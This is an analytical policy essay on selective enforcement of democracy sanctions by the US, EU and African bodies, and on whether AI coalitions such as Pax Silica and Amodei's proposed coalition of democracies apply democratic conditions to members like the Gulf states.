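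To identify unusually lenient or harsh treatment, researchers predicted each country's sanctions from its breaches alone, such as coups, state violence, a low level of democracy or the possession of nuclear facilities. They then compared these predictions with the sanctions the EU and the United States actually imposed. Egypt and China received less punishment than their conduct predicted, while Myanmar and Iran received more. By this measure, American sanctions on Cuba were unwarranted in 24 of the 27 years studied.

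The benchmark reflects how the EU and the United States usually treated similar countries, and that treatment may itself be unjust. The model also produced some strange results, such as that the EU should have sanctioned Russia in 22 of the years studied and Bulgaria in 24. Bulgaria was an electoral democracy for most of that time and joined the EU in 2007, so the lack of sanctions against it is poor evidence of favouritism.

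Countries with an American defence pact were much less likely to be under American sanctions, with odds about 0.16 times as high (e^−1.82, from an estimated weight of −1.82). For example, a country with a 20 percent chance of being under sanctions without a pact would have had a chance of about 4 percent with one. Countries that had a defence pact with at least one EU member state were instead more likely to be under EU sanctions, with odds about 1.9 times as high.

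Some of these EU "allies" were African states such as Gabon and the Central African Republic, which are much poorer and weaker than most American treaty allies. The result therefore does not show that the EU is harder on the partners it needs most. When Schneider and colleagues looked only at pacts with former colonies, they found that these allies were more likely to face sanctions, but the sanctions tended to be milder.

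Former colonies of EU states were less likely to face EU sanctions, and Schneider and colleagues note that von Soest and Wahman also found leniency towards former colonies. Loyalty to old partners may explain this leniency, but a country's colonial past is hard to separate statistically from its other lasting features. For the United States the relationship was reversed, but that result depended on sanctions against the Marshall Islands alone.

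The result for American allies depends on which country-years and sanctions are included. It reversed when Schneider and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the 2,398 country-years in which a state had done something that might plausibly draw sanctions. This is close to the comparison that the invented example calls for. The result also reversed when they examined only sanctions that presidents had imposed without Congress. American allies may therefore have escaped sanctions largely because they committed fewer breaches of the kind that draw them.

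Coups roughly doubled the odds of being under EU sanctions and raised the odds of being under American sanctions by about half, but the sanctions on countries that had had coups tended to be less severe. The evidence on severity is weaker, though it fits the American response to Thailand, where officials acted quickly but suspended little. An enforcer can apply its rule reliably and still impose light penalties, and a simple count of sanctions would miss that leniency.

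### Oil and votes in international organisations

International organisations penalise members mainly by suspending them. In *The Punishment Phase*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2014) counted 95 suspensions since the Second World War, of which 53 followed coups, rigged elections, repression or similar political breaches. Suspension was rare compared with the number of breaches. Only 18 of the 229 founding charters they examined both provided for suspension and mentioned democracy, human rights or the rule of law, but some organisations suspended members without any such text.

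In this early analysis, powerful states were less likely to be suspended, while states that had committed grave breaches or been suspended before were more likely to be. American allies also seemed less likely to be suspended for human rights breaches, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

The later study by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, *Credible Commitments?*, found clearer evidence of favouritism. In data from 1980 to 2010, organisations protected geopolitically important members from suspension, particularly those with large oil resources. Suspensions were also rarer in organisations whose size or voting rules gave more members a chance to block them.

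This result is hard to reconcile with the working paper by von Soest and Wahman, in which oil production had no clear effect on Western democratic sanctions. However, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas measured oil wealth rather than annual production, and they looked at decisions by many organisations, whose members may include an oil exporter's customers and neighbours. Oil may protect a government better in a vote among fellow members than in a sanctions decision by the United States or the European Union.

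The finding on voting rules could explain selective enforcement even where most members do not favour the offender. An offender may need only a few supportive members if the rules let them block a decision. EU sanctions require unanimity, so one government that values a trading partner can protect it even if all the others want to act. Selective enforcement is therefore weak evidence of what most members wanted.

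### African and outside sanctioners

African organisations and Western governments often respond to the same events in Africa, so their responses can usefully be compared. In *Democratic sanctions in Africa*, Corda (2024) compared how the two groups had used democratic sanctions since the 1990s and found growing inconsistency in recent years.

Corda's later article, *In-Group We Trust, No More?* (2026), covers 54 African countries from 1990 to 2021. Democratic sanctions were in place in 261 of the 1,782 country-years. Corda finds that coups strongly raised the chance of sanctions, and that elections in which the government harassed the opposition raised it by less. Neither a gradual loss of civil liberties nor trade with the country's largest potential Western sanctioner had a clear effect. Her model did not include military bases or troop contributions, so it cannot show whether governments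 spared African states from sanctions in return for the kind of help that Chad provided.

Corda mainly studied which sanctions succeed. The odds of success were about four times as high when African organisations took part as when only outsiders imposed sanctions. She counted partial success and negotiated settlements as successes, along with full compliance. Harsher economic measures did not explain the difference. Political rights, such as freer elections, also improved more often after African involvement, but civil liberties did not.

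Corda attributes the advantage to the greater legitimacy of African organisations among their own members. The advantage disappeared after 2014, which she blames on the organisations' failure to penalise Burkina Faso that year, Zimbabwe in 2017 and Chad in 2021. The timing is suggestive, but her model compares only the periods before and after 2014, so other changes in those years, such as authoritarian powers' growing support for governments under sanctions, could have contributed. African organisations almost never acted alone, so she is comparing outside sanctions with and without African partners.

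Only a few of these datasets include the coups since 2020. Lendzoumbou (2025), in *Aid sanctions and constitutional order*, examined 35 coups in 19 sub-Saharan states from 1990 to 2023. The United States imposed aid sanctions in 83 percent of cases and France in 40 percent. Lendzoumbou takes the French figure as evidence that strategic interests often override democratic conditions.

The gap might reflect differences between the two governments' rules, but it cannot reflect differences between the coups, because both governments were responding to the same set. Section 7008 limits American officials' choices. If French officials have more discretion, France would be expected to penalise coups at a lower rate. Showing whether it treated strategically useful governments more leniently would require comparing the coups it penalised with those it ignored.

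The United States responded more strictly to coups in sub-Saharan Africa than to Egypt's, and usually penalised them, including those in some security partners. But no sub-Saharan state received military aid on Egypt's scale, so the high rate of penalties may partly reflect how little the United States stood to lose.

*Patterns of African Union Sanctions on Coups d'État* (2025) proposes that the African Union's (AU) decisions follow both the political interests of member states and the principle of civilian control over the army. That principle helps explain why the AU kept Sudan suspended while its army held power, but it cannot explain why the AU accepted a transition run by officers in Chad. Member states' interest in Chadian troops better explains that decision.

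### What these comparisons cannot settle

Researchers do not agree on how to identify a strategically valued state. Schneider and colleagues counted defence pacts, a measure that includes Thailand but leaves out Egypt and Saudi Arabia, because neither had a mutual defence treaty with the United States in the period they studied. Anyone who relies on this measure will misjudge why Washington treated Thailand and Egypt differently. Oil, foreign investment and agreement on foreign policy each capture another part of a state's value, but none of them accounts for a naval base or a peace treaty with Israel.

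Counts of published sanctions also leave out threats that worked. Guijarro Usobiaga argues that rulers who face strong constraints at home tend to give way before the EU acts. A state may therefore have avoided sanctions because it received special protection or because it yielded to a private warning. Von Soest and Wahman doubt that rulers often yield to threats of democratic sanctions, since a ruler who gives way can lose power. Coups that never took place are even harder to account for. Chin and Kirkpatrick (2023) describe the view that the threat of sanctions deterred plotters after the Cold War, particularly in countries dependent on Western aid. If it did, the record underrepresents the states where the threat was most credible.

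Langer (2024), in *Western Sanctions and Coups d'État*, found that Western sanctions raised the yearly probability of a coup by 1.7 percentage points after the Cold War. Some of the association between coups and sanctions may therefore exist because sanctions already in place made coups more likely.

Leverage creates a similar problem. Aid gives an enforcer something to withdraw, but governments also give aid to states they value. The positive link between American aid and American sanctions could mean that Washington acts where it has influence. But the link is an average across all recipients, so it could hide a tendency to spare the few that matter most, such as Egypt.

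There are also far fewer separate decisions than country-years in the data. The 901 American sanction years in Schneider and colleagues' data came from 133 years in which the United States imposed new sanctions, and the EU's 438 came from 72. A long dispute, such as the one with Cuba, is counted again every year. When Schneider and colleagues looked only at new sanctions, several of their results weakened or changed direction, although the main results of von Soest and Wahman's working paper held up in a similar test. Coups against elected leaders in highly valued states are rarer still, so no statistical method can estimate with much confidence how enforcers treat them.

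### Which explanations have the most support

The visibility of a breach is the best-supported explanation for whether it is punished. Studies of the United States, the EU and Africa, using different data and methods, found that coups raised the chance of sanctions. Gradual repression often went unpunished, even in states of little strategic value. Much of the apparent leniency towards the Gulf monarchies would therefore exist even if nobody needed their oil or bases. Egypt in 2013 is more unusual, because the United States avoided applying its rule after a coup, the kind of breach that most reliably leads to a penalty.

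The next factor is the target's weakness, though the evidence for it is less uniform than for coups. The United States more often sanctioned poor states and those in economic trouble, and the EU more often sanctioned those with protests. These findings don't show whether officials were looking for places where pressure would work or where it would do them little harm.

There is real but uneven evidence that strategic value protects states from enforcement. Agreement with the West on foreign policy reduced the chance of democratic sanctions, regional organisations were more lenient towards important states after flawed elections, and oil protected members from suspension. However, findings on formal alliances contradict each other. Strategic value seems to matter most when the breach is debatable, as it was in Chad. Enforcers usually act after a clear coup even if the state is useful to them,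 as in Thailand and Niger, unless they have an exceptional amount to lose.

The one large study that tested whether voting rules affect enforcement found strong evidence that they do. These rules help explain why organisations fail to act even when many members want to. They matter less for the United States, where the executive can usually act alone.

Ordinary trade has the weakest support as a reason for leniency. Von Soest and Wahman's working paper found no clear effect from exports to the enforcer, and Corda's study of Africa found none from trade with the main Western partner. Schneider and colleagues found that countries buying more American goods were less likely to be under American sanctions but more likely to face new ones. Foreign investment is the main exception. In von Soest and Wahman's article, it was associated with fewer democratic sanctions. Investors may lobby for leniency,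 but they also prefer stable countries, where Western governments have fewer occasions to impose sanctions.

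## Which states AI coalitions admit

Governments have had decades to apply or avoid applying the democracy clauses in their laws and treaties. Coalitions on artificial intelligence (AI) are much newer and have no comparable record of penalties, so the best evidence about them is which states they admit.

A democracy-restricted AI regime would reserve membership, advanced chips or the most capable AI models for states judged democratic. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed a coalition that comes close to this. Pax Silica, the main US-led AI group, sets no democratic condition and admitted two Gulf monarchies about a month after its launch.

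### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Amodei made his proposal in the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power, and thinks a country with powerful AI could overwhelm one three years behind. He also fears AI could make repression permanent. Automated weapons might carry out orders that soldiers would refuse, and AI surveillance could infer the most private details of every citizen's life. He therefore wants the most powerful nations to be democracies, or at least to have strong protections against such uses.

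Amodei's proposed coalition would start with "ideologically aligned democracies" and later admit less aligned countries that were prepared to meet its standards. Members would freely share chips and the machines that make them, coordinate safety rules, defend one another against hostile uses of AI and spread its economic benefits. Amodei hopes the whole world would eventually join, and wants to make membership steadily more attractive and increase the disadvantages of exclusion.

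In this plan, a state's form of government mainly affects how early it can join. Later entrants would be judged on their conduct. They would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those Amodei recommends for the United States. These include court and legislative oversight of autonomous weapons, a ban on fully autonomous weapons at home, and access to AI as capable as the government's for people who face government action.

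A monarchy could accept all of these standards without holding an election, but some would have little effect there, because a court cannot restrict a ruler's weapons if the ruler can dismiss the judges. It could also meet the standards and remain very repressive. The UAE's 2024 mass trial of government critics, for example, did not require AI. Whether such a trial would disqualify a state would depend on how broadly the coalition interpreted its ban on repression.

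The United States might also fall short. Amodei points out that current US law lets agencies buy Americans' data from private companies and analyse it in bulk, a gap he wants to close. If the coalition required every member to close this gap, the United States, its likely leader, would have to change its own law to qualify. If it required this only of later entrants, they could legitimately complain of a double standard.

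Amodei does not say who would judge applicants, or what would happen to a member that stopped meeting the standards. The history of democracy clauses suggests that these details matter as much as the standards. If members had to agree unanimously on a penalty, one government with close ties to the offender could block it. If Washington decided alone, it could avoid an unwelcome finding, as it did over Egypt. An independent panel might be more consistent, but it would need access to police and military systems, which might conflict with Amodei's promise that each nation would keep "full authority over its own affairs".

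His essay is also ambiguous about who would be denied chips. In one place he proposes denying the AI supply chain to "those outside" the coalition, and in another to "adversaries". China would be denied chips under either wording, but the difference matters for non-aligned states, which avoid a lasting commitment to either the US-led or the Chinese-led camp. Under the broader wording, such a state would lose access to chips for not joining, even if it had threatened nobody.

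Anthropic would benefit commercially from tighter limits on Chinese competitors. That is a reason to examine the proposal carefully, but it does not make Amodei's worry about repression less serious.

### The G7 discussion

Amodei took the idea to the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France, later that month. At a closed lunch with President Donald Trump and other leaders, he and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, which cites CNBC's anonymous sources.

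One of these people said that Amodei had proposed structured access to the most advanced models and trade in chips and critical components that excluded China. In that account, the coalition is defined by its exclusion of China, with no mention of a democratic test for other states. The account covers only part of a private conversation, so Amodei may have said more about standards.

At a lunch that produced no binding commitments, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested an international forum to set globally accepted standards for testing AI and give impartial analysis of its risks. Such a forum would not hand out chips, so it would have less reason to exclude anyone.

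Five days earlier, on 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a security concern. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that the order covered "any foreign national, whether inside the US or outside". Anthropic disabled both models worldwide to comply. Canadians and Japanese therefore lost access on the same terms as Emiratis or Chinese, which suggests that democratic allies might have little protection. A coalition that promised its members access would have to limit the US government's freedom to impose such controls, and the government might resist that more strongly than any rule about elections.

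### How Pax Silica grew

The State Department launched Pax Silica on 12 December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by ITIF, an American technology policy institute.

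Qatar and the UAE joined the State Department's AI initiative in January 2026, and India joined in February. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who designed the initiative, announced nine more signatories at a Washington summit in June, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). They included Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina and Kazakhstan, and the European Commission signed for the EU. ITIF counted 25 signatories by August. In November, India, the United States and eight other countries signed a further declaration that treats protecting AI supply chains as a shared task, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

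The founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, does not mention democracy, elections or human rights. It refers to "trusted partners" and to suppliers "committed to fair market practices", and calls for cooperation to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". It has no procedure for judging or suspending members. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information described the declaration as non-binding.

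At the June summit, 35 governments signed a separate text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. It favours light regulation, private investment and joint exports of AI technology. Its closing line, the nearest it comes to a political standard, names "entrepreneurship, innovation, and the rule of law" as shared values. The signatories did not define the rule of law or provide any way to check compliance with it. Bahrain's ambassador signed too, although Bahrain had not been admitted to Pax Silica itself, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026).

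### No democratic test to breach

Pax Silica does not require its members to be democracies, so admitting an absolute monarchy breaks no such rule, as was also the case with Washington's alliances with the Gulf states.

Helberg has been fairly open about valuing Pax Silica members' capabilities and supply chains more than their ideology. In a January 2026 talk, transcribed in Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), he called the group a "coalition of capable partners". The following month he told Jewish Insider that Israel and Qatar had signed the same document because they agreed that "shared supply chains are more important than shared ideologies". Anton Leicht's *Forging a Pax Silica* describes a wider change in the basis of American alliances, from shared values to "mutual technological leverage".

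The membership shows that Washington wanted resources the AI industry needs, rather than democracy. CEPA, an American think tank, found the criteria unclear but observed that most early signatories control something the industry cannot easily do without. Japan, for example, supplies chemicals and optics. Helberg estimated in January that the group accounted for about 76 percent of the world's semiconductor manufacturing capacity. The UAE and Qatar can offer energy and capital, though they do not make advanced chips.

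American officials also cared about how partners regulate AI. Helberg said the biggest obstacle to working with the EU on economic security was its approach to AI and software, which he thought far too restrictive. The EU signed in June, five months after the UAE and Qatar. If democracy had been the main criterion, the EU would have been among the easiest partners to admit.

Good relations with China did not necessarily rule out membership. A journalist asked Helberg whether Kazakhstan, Vietnam and other mineral-rich countries on good terms with China were too much "on the fence" to join. He answered "probably not", saying that minerals were much less sensitive than chip manufacturing. Kazakhstan, an authoritarian state, joined in June, when Helberg also announced plans for a joint economic security zone there to protect mineral supplies. He had earlier rejected a "purity test" for partners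 that had done business with China, saying the United States would "quickly run out of friends". He preferred to "trust but verify", with specific safeguards for technology.

These remarks suggest a standard that Pax Silica could apply selectively. If the group rejected one state for using Chinese network equipment but admitted another that used the same equipment, the rejected state could complain of unequal treatment under the group's own terms. Unclear criteria would make that complaint hard to prove. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Jeffrey Bean of ORF America reports criticism that the group's membership is inconsistent because it leaves out Canada and Mexico. He still considers Pax Silica the group best placed to maintain American technological leadership.

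Sergio Gor, the US ambassador to India, was less careful than Helberg. When India signed, he said that Pax Silica was about "whether free societies will control the commanding heights" of the world economy, and contrasted it with "surveillance states" that use technology to control their people (Open Magazine, *India Joins Pax Silica Declaration at Global AI Impact Summit*, 2026). The UAE and Qatar, neither of which lets voters choose its ruler, had joined a month earlier. Critics can fairly call Gor's description hypocritical, but his speech did not make democracy a condition of membership.

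Leaving out a democratic condition allows the group to include important suppliers without pretending that they are democracies, and Helberg credits the omission with bringing Israel and Qatar into one framework. But it also leaves members with no agreed basis for objecting if one of them uses the shared technology to repress its people.

### Other groupings and the 2025 chip rule

Two older groups of governments refer to political values but do not require proof of free elections. The 15 founding members of the Global Partnership on AI pledged in 2020 to support AI consistent with human rights and shared democratic values. The founders included no Gulf monarchies, but they did include Singapore, which a single party has governed since independence. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which Japan launched in May 2024, is open to governments that support the G7's principles for advanced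 AI. The UAE was an original member. Neither group allocates chips, so members gain less than they would from joining Amodei's coalition.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 rationed advanced American chips by dividing countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany, Australia and Taiwan, could buy the chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other states under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most other countries were in the middle tier, which limited how much computing power they could import.

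The tiers only partly matched democracy ratings. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, classed all eighteen top-tier allies as free. It also rated Poland, Portugal and Switzerland free, but they were in the middle tier with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which it rated not free. In practice only democracies reached the top tier, but being a democracy and an ally was not enough, since Poland and Portugal belong to NATO.

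*U.S. AI Statecraft* (2025), Pablo Chavez's study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that important partners complained about the U.S. rule on chip exports. They could not tell whether they had been restricted because of their politics, the risk of technology leaking or the way they might use the chips. A government that does not know why it was restricted does not know what to change, so the rule did not clearly reward middle-tier democracies for being democratic or give autocracies a clear reason to reform.

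The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. Under it, India had been in the middle tier, with access to advanced chips only under licence (Bhandari 2026, *India Signs the Pax Silica*). Thirteen months after the rule appeared, with no change in its system of government, India signed a declaration that promises trusted partners access to the full range of American AI technology. Bhandari attributes the American interest largely to a wish to displace Chinese suppliers.

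### Chip deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

Companies announced the largest Gulf AI projects during Trump's visit to the region, in the same month that his administration rescinded the chip rule. Chavez compared four deals, using information public by October 2025. G42 is the UAE's leading AI company, and HUMAIN is an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.

| Deal | Planned size | Who runs the AI systems | American oversight |
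|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, UAE, 2024 | $1.5 billion investment | Microsoft | Binding security agreement and export licence |
| Stargate UAE, 2025 | 1 gigawatt at first, up to 5 later | American firms, including OpenAI and Oracle | Government partnership, detailed terms unsettled |
| Amazon and HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia, 2025 | More than $5 billion | Amazon runs the cloud, HUMAIN its own models | Ordinary export controls |
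| Nvidia and HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia, 2025 | 18,000 chips at first | HUMAIN | Ordinary export controls |

Under a preliminary agreement, the UAE could reportedly import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips a year. About 100,000 would go to G42's systems and the rest to American companies operating in the country. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and HUMAIN each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips.

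Saudi Arabia obtained its deals without joining Pax Silica. Helberg had only just held a first round of talks with Riyadh when the UAE signed in January 2026, according to Gulf News' *Major move*. Because states can get American chips without joining, membership is less valuable than it would be in Amodei's coalition.

### The case for Gulf partnerships

Supporters of the deals argue that they have already reduced Chinese influence. G42 had ties to Chinese firms such as Huawei. As it moved closer to Microsoft, it removed Huawei equipment, sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies and agreed to screening that excludes Chinese customers. Some of these steps went further than the agreement with Microsoft required.

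That agreement also gives Microsoft ways to enforce its terms. A joint committee is supposed to review compliance every quarter, and Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London rather than in Emirati courts. Microsoft also runs its own cloud inside G42's data centres, so it can control who uses the chips there. Chavez reports that the licences for later Gulf projects were expected to ban Chinese technology and personnel and to give the United States inspection rights. In February 2026 G42 offered to let partners continuously track where its American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised.

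Helberg accepts that exporting technology reduces the American lead somewhat, but thinks the United States will not win the race with China using technology "that no one uses." A country that builds its industry on American systems also has a reason to stay on good terms with Washington.

This argument depends on how easily the Gulf states could buy from China instead. Chavez warned in 2025 that China was rapidly improving its chips and expanding its cloud services abroad. Bhandari, writing a few months later, found that American export controls had left Chinese firms so short of chips that they were giving up markets such as India to meet demand at home. If China cannot supply its own customers, it is a weaker alternative for Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, and Washington can ask for more in return for American chips.

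Chavez acknowledges that these partnerships "are not with democracies" but believes they could still spread democratic values if the United States built transparency and accountability into the data centres. That would be a real benefit, but the known terms deal mostly with keeping chips and software away from China and do much less to protect people in the Gulf from their own governments.

### The case against

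The strongest opposing argument is in Amodei's essay, although it does not discuss the Gulf deals. If advanced AI could make an autocracy permanent, supplying an autocrat with enormous computing power is dangerous even if no chips reach China. The HUMAIN factories are the clearest concern because a state-owned company, rather than an American operator, would run them and train national models there.

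The United States may also gradually lose track of how large a data centre has become. Chavez describes one that starts with 100,000 licensed chips, then adds a few thousand more, extra power and another building. Each addition looks minor and complies with the rules, so nobody reviews the whole site again. After several rounds, it is far larger than anything American officials have assessed. He also warns that once a government runs its own systems, it can set its own norms on data and surveillance, even if no technology leaks.

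Officials could respond to a breach by revoking export licences, but Chavez notes that this is expensive and politically difficult, and usually happens after the damage is done. A data centre that runs American companies' products would put officials under pressure to overlook a breach, much as arms contracts did with Egypt, and the data centre's owners would know about that pressure.

Chavez suggests clearer criteria for deciding who gets access to chips. He would consider a country's strategic alignment, the strength of its institutions, the intended use of the chips and the size of the project. He would treat military use and mass surveillance as risks, and set tighter conditions for countries without credible oversight. These criteria assess conduct and institutions rather than elections, so they resemble the later stage of Amodei's coalition. They are also more practical than waiting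 for the Gulf monarchies to become democracies. The United States could license chips for hospitals and universities but refuse them for a police surveillance system, and inspectors could check how the chips were used.

The test would still leave room for favouritism, because officials could interpret "strategic alignment" almost however they wanted. A useful partner's alignment could make up for its weak institutions. If the United States published its reasons for each decision, other governments could better judge whether it treated similar applicants alike.

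### Gulf money in Anthropic

In a message to staff that WIRED obtained in July 2025, Amodei said Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators and that he was unhappy about it, but argued that Anthropic needed Gulf capital to keep up with its competitors.

He wanted the investment to be purely financial, and he still opposed building large AI training centres in the Gulf because that would give authoritarian governments control over part of the AI supply chain. He recognised that investors could gain some soft power simply because a company hoped for more of their money later. In response, he proposed seeing how much Anthropic could raise without making concessions and refusing any that investors requested.

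Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic's September 2025 funding round. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, co-led a $30 billion round in February 2026 that valued Anthropic at $380 billion. The round's investors together bought about 8 percent of the company, so MGX did not gain control through it. But MGX is close to the Emirati government, and it joined the UAE's delegation at the Pax Silica summit in June.

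Amodei can consistently accept Gulf investment and oppose Gulf training centres, because taking a government's money is different from giving it chips. His position is more awkward when he recommends rules for a coalition that the UAE might ask to join. Chavez warns that Gulf capital could lead American companies to take positions on governance or human rights that they would otherwise avoid. Amodei's essay gives no sign of this, since it proposes conditions that the UAE would find hard to meet. But an AI company with Gulf investors would be a poor choice to judge whether Gulf governments had met those conditions.

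## How double standards affect legitimacy with excluded and non-aligned states

Pax Silica has no democracy requirement. In an AI regime that did, members would have reasons to make exceptions for useful partners. Critics expect such exceptions to reduce the regime's legitimacy, meaning the belief among those subject to it that it has a right to be obeyed, apart from any force or reward.

The argument is that when officials penalise one state and spare another that did the same thing, other governments notice, conclude that the principle is a pretext for the enforcer's interests, and then comply less willingly or build their own institutions. Egypt and Chad show that enforcers do make such exceptions and that critics notice them. It is harder to show that people then stop believing in the principle or that governments change their behaviour.

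### Why consistency should matter

International law depends heavily on voluntary compliance, because no world government can enforce it. In *Fairness in International Law and Institutions*, the legal scholar Franck argued that states comply more readily with rules they consider legitimate, and that four properties make a rule legitimate. Such a rule has a clear meaning (determinacy), carries signs of authority such as ceremony or long tradition (symbolic validation), treats like cases alike (coherence), and conforms to the community's basic rules about how rules are made (adherence).

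Selective enforcement violates coherence. Franck imagines creditors forgiving the debts only of poor countries whose names begin with A to M. The other debtors would reject the scheme as arbitrary, even though it helped some poor countries. He borrows a related point from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who disliked laws that apply a principle to some people but not others for no good reason. Someone who opposes strict liability for accidents might still prefer imposing it on makers of both cars and washing machines to imposing it on only one group.

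Rules can treat states differently and still be coherent. World trade rules forbid members from favouring one trading partner over another, but let rich countries give poorer ones easier access to their markets. Franck accepts such a distinction if it rests on a principle that applies generally. An AI coalition could therefore demand more inspections in countries with weak courts, as long as it did so in all of them. It could even admit states openly for their energy or minerals. But it could not coherently reject one state for lacking elections and accept another that also lacked them.

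A clear rule is also harder to evade. In the 1980s Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over the mining of its harbours. The United States had reserved the right to keep domestic matters out of the court, and to decide for itself which matters were domestic. Its lawyers never invoked this reservation, and Franck thinks this was because nobody could seriously call the mining of foreign harbours a domestic matter. But a clear term did not bind American officials over Egypt in 2013, because Section 7008 let them avoid saying whether there had been a coup.

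Some scholars doubt that legitimacy has much influence on states. In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, Hurd describes the view that only material power matters where no central authority exists, and the view that states follow rules only when doing so serves their interests. If either is right, a coalition with enough chips to offer could survive a reputation for hypocrisy.

### How Americans react to charges of hypocrisy

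In August and September 2021, 2,452 American adults took part in a survey experiment on whataboutism, the tactic of answering an accusation by pointing to the accuser's own record. Each read two invented stories set in 2027. In one, a foreign government secretly gave $60 million to a candidate in France's presidential election. In the other, a government held refugees in overcrowded centres where guards reportedly attacked them. In both stories, the United States condemned the government's conduct and promised to punish it.

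The researchers randomly chose Russia, Turkey or Germany as the offender and varied whether its government made no comment, denied the charge, or accused the United States of double standards. The accusation cited American misdeeds that were similar and recent, similar but decades old, or unrelated. In the story, independent fact-checkers had confirmed these misdeeds. The table compares the three versions of the accusation with making no comment.

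| American misdeeds cited in reply | Approval of US behaviour | Support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Similar and recent | 18 points lower | 10 points lower |
| Similar but decades old | 13 points lower | 9 points lower |
| Unrelated | 7 points lower | No clear change |

The accuser's identity made little difference. Approval fell by 21 points when Russia made the charge and by 22 when Germany did. The effect looked smaller for Turkey, perhaps because participants already knew about its role in the Syrian refugee crisis. People apparently judged whether the comparison was apt rather than whether they liked the government making it.

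The experiment also supports the claim that inconsistency makes a principle look like a pretext. Participants who read about similar recent misdeeds were more likely to doubt that the United States was genuinely committed to democracy or human rights. That doubt accounted for nearly a third of the lost approval, and doubts about America's right to police other countries accounted for another 12 percent.

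These participants were Americans judging their own government, so the results are not direct evidence about people in India or Kenya, let alone their governments. They do suggest that an AI coalition with a record of favouritism might first lose support at home, with voters in member states becoming less willing to back penalties against the next offender.

Officials also cannot assume that voters want leniency for allies. In a 2023 survey experiment, 4,002 American adults said whether they would support attacking an invented country's nuclear sites. Support was 37.3 percent if the country respected human rights and 47.9 percent if it imprisoned or tortured people for their beliefs. When the country was abusive, whether it was an American ally changed support by only half a percentage point, and a smaller survey in 2022 gave a consistent result. However, the invented country was always a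 democracy, and people may feel differently about sanctions or chip exports than about bombing.

### What people value in international bodies

Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, studied the broader question of what makes people trust an international organisation. In late 2016, they surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. They randomly assigned participants to groups, most of which read one favourable sentence about the United Nations or the International Monetary Fund, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10.

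| Quality described | Average rise in confidence |
|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | 0.53 |
| Efficient decisions | 0.46 |
| Open decision-making | 0.43 |
| Equal distribution of benefits | 0.38 |
| Effective problem-solving | 0.37 |
| Equal say in decisions | 0.26 |

All six qualities modestly raised confidence. Being good for democracy had the largest effect and equal say the smallest. Equal say had no statistically clear effect when Dellmuth and colleagues looked at security, economic and climate policy separately. These results are encouraging for a coalition that really would promote democracy, and they suggest that people in countries outside it might forgive some inequality in how it was run.

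But the experiment did not test selective enforcement. The sentence about fair procedure described having an equal say, and no group read about an organisation that punished one member and spared another. Because the wording was favourable, the results may also understate the harm done by bad news, since people tend to react more strongly to negative information. Almost every state belongs to the UN and the IMF, so participants were not judging an organisation that had excluded their country.

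Dellmuth and colleagues mention that many African governments see the International Criminal Court as less legitimate because they believe it holds African leaders to a different standard from others. This case is closer to selective enforcement of democracy clauses because it concerns governments and the unequal application of a rule. However, it comes from their review of earlier work, so their experiment does not show how much the perceived unfairness matters.

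### The Munich survey of nine countries

In a more recent survey, conducted in July 2024, the firm Kekst CNC asked 9,033 adults in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey what they thought of Western governments' behaviour. Eisentraut (2024), in *Standard Deviation*, analysed the results for the Munich Security Conference, an annual forum on international security.

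The respondents did not see the West as especially law-abiding. In most of the nine countries, more respondents said that the United States frequently broke international rules than said the same of China. China did worse only in Brazil and India. The United States also did worse than Russia in Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. European countries had a better reputation than the United States in almost every country.

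Across the nine countries, 72 percent of respondents still said that international rules represent the values and needs of most countries, while 22 percent said they represent only those of the West. A majority in every country took the first view, with the lowest share in Saudi Arabia, at 59 percent. Overall, 54 percent said that democracies generally follow international rules, compared with 26 percent for autocracies.

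These answers weaken the claim that double standards discredit the principle itself. Many respondents thought Western governments broke the rules, but few concluded that the rules were a Western pretext. Respondents seemed to want the rules applied more evenly, since 68 percent said a good leader criticises partners who break them.

The survey is limited as evidence about democracy clauses because it covered international rules in general, including respect for borders. Many people who support those rules may still object to foreign judgements about their elections. The survey also took place only once, so it cannot show whether confidence was falling or whether double standards were the reason. Asked about the future, 61 percent of respondents wanted their country to put relations with individual countries ahead of investment in international organisations, which is discouraging for any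 new international body.

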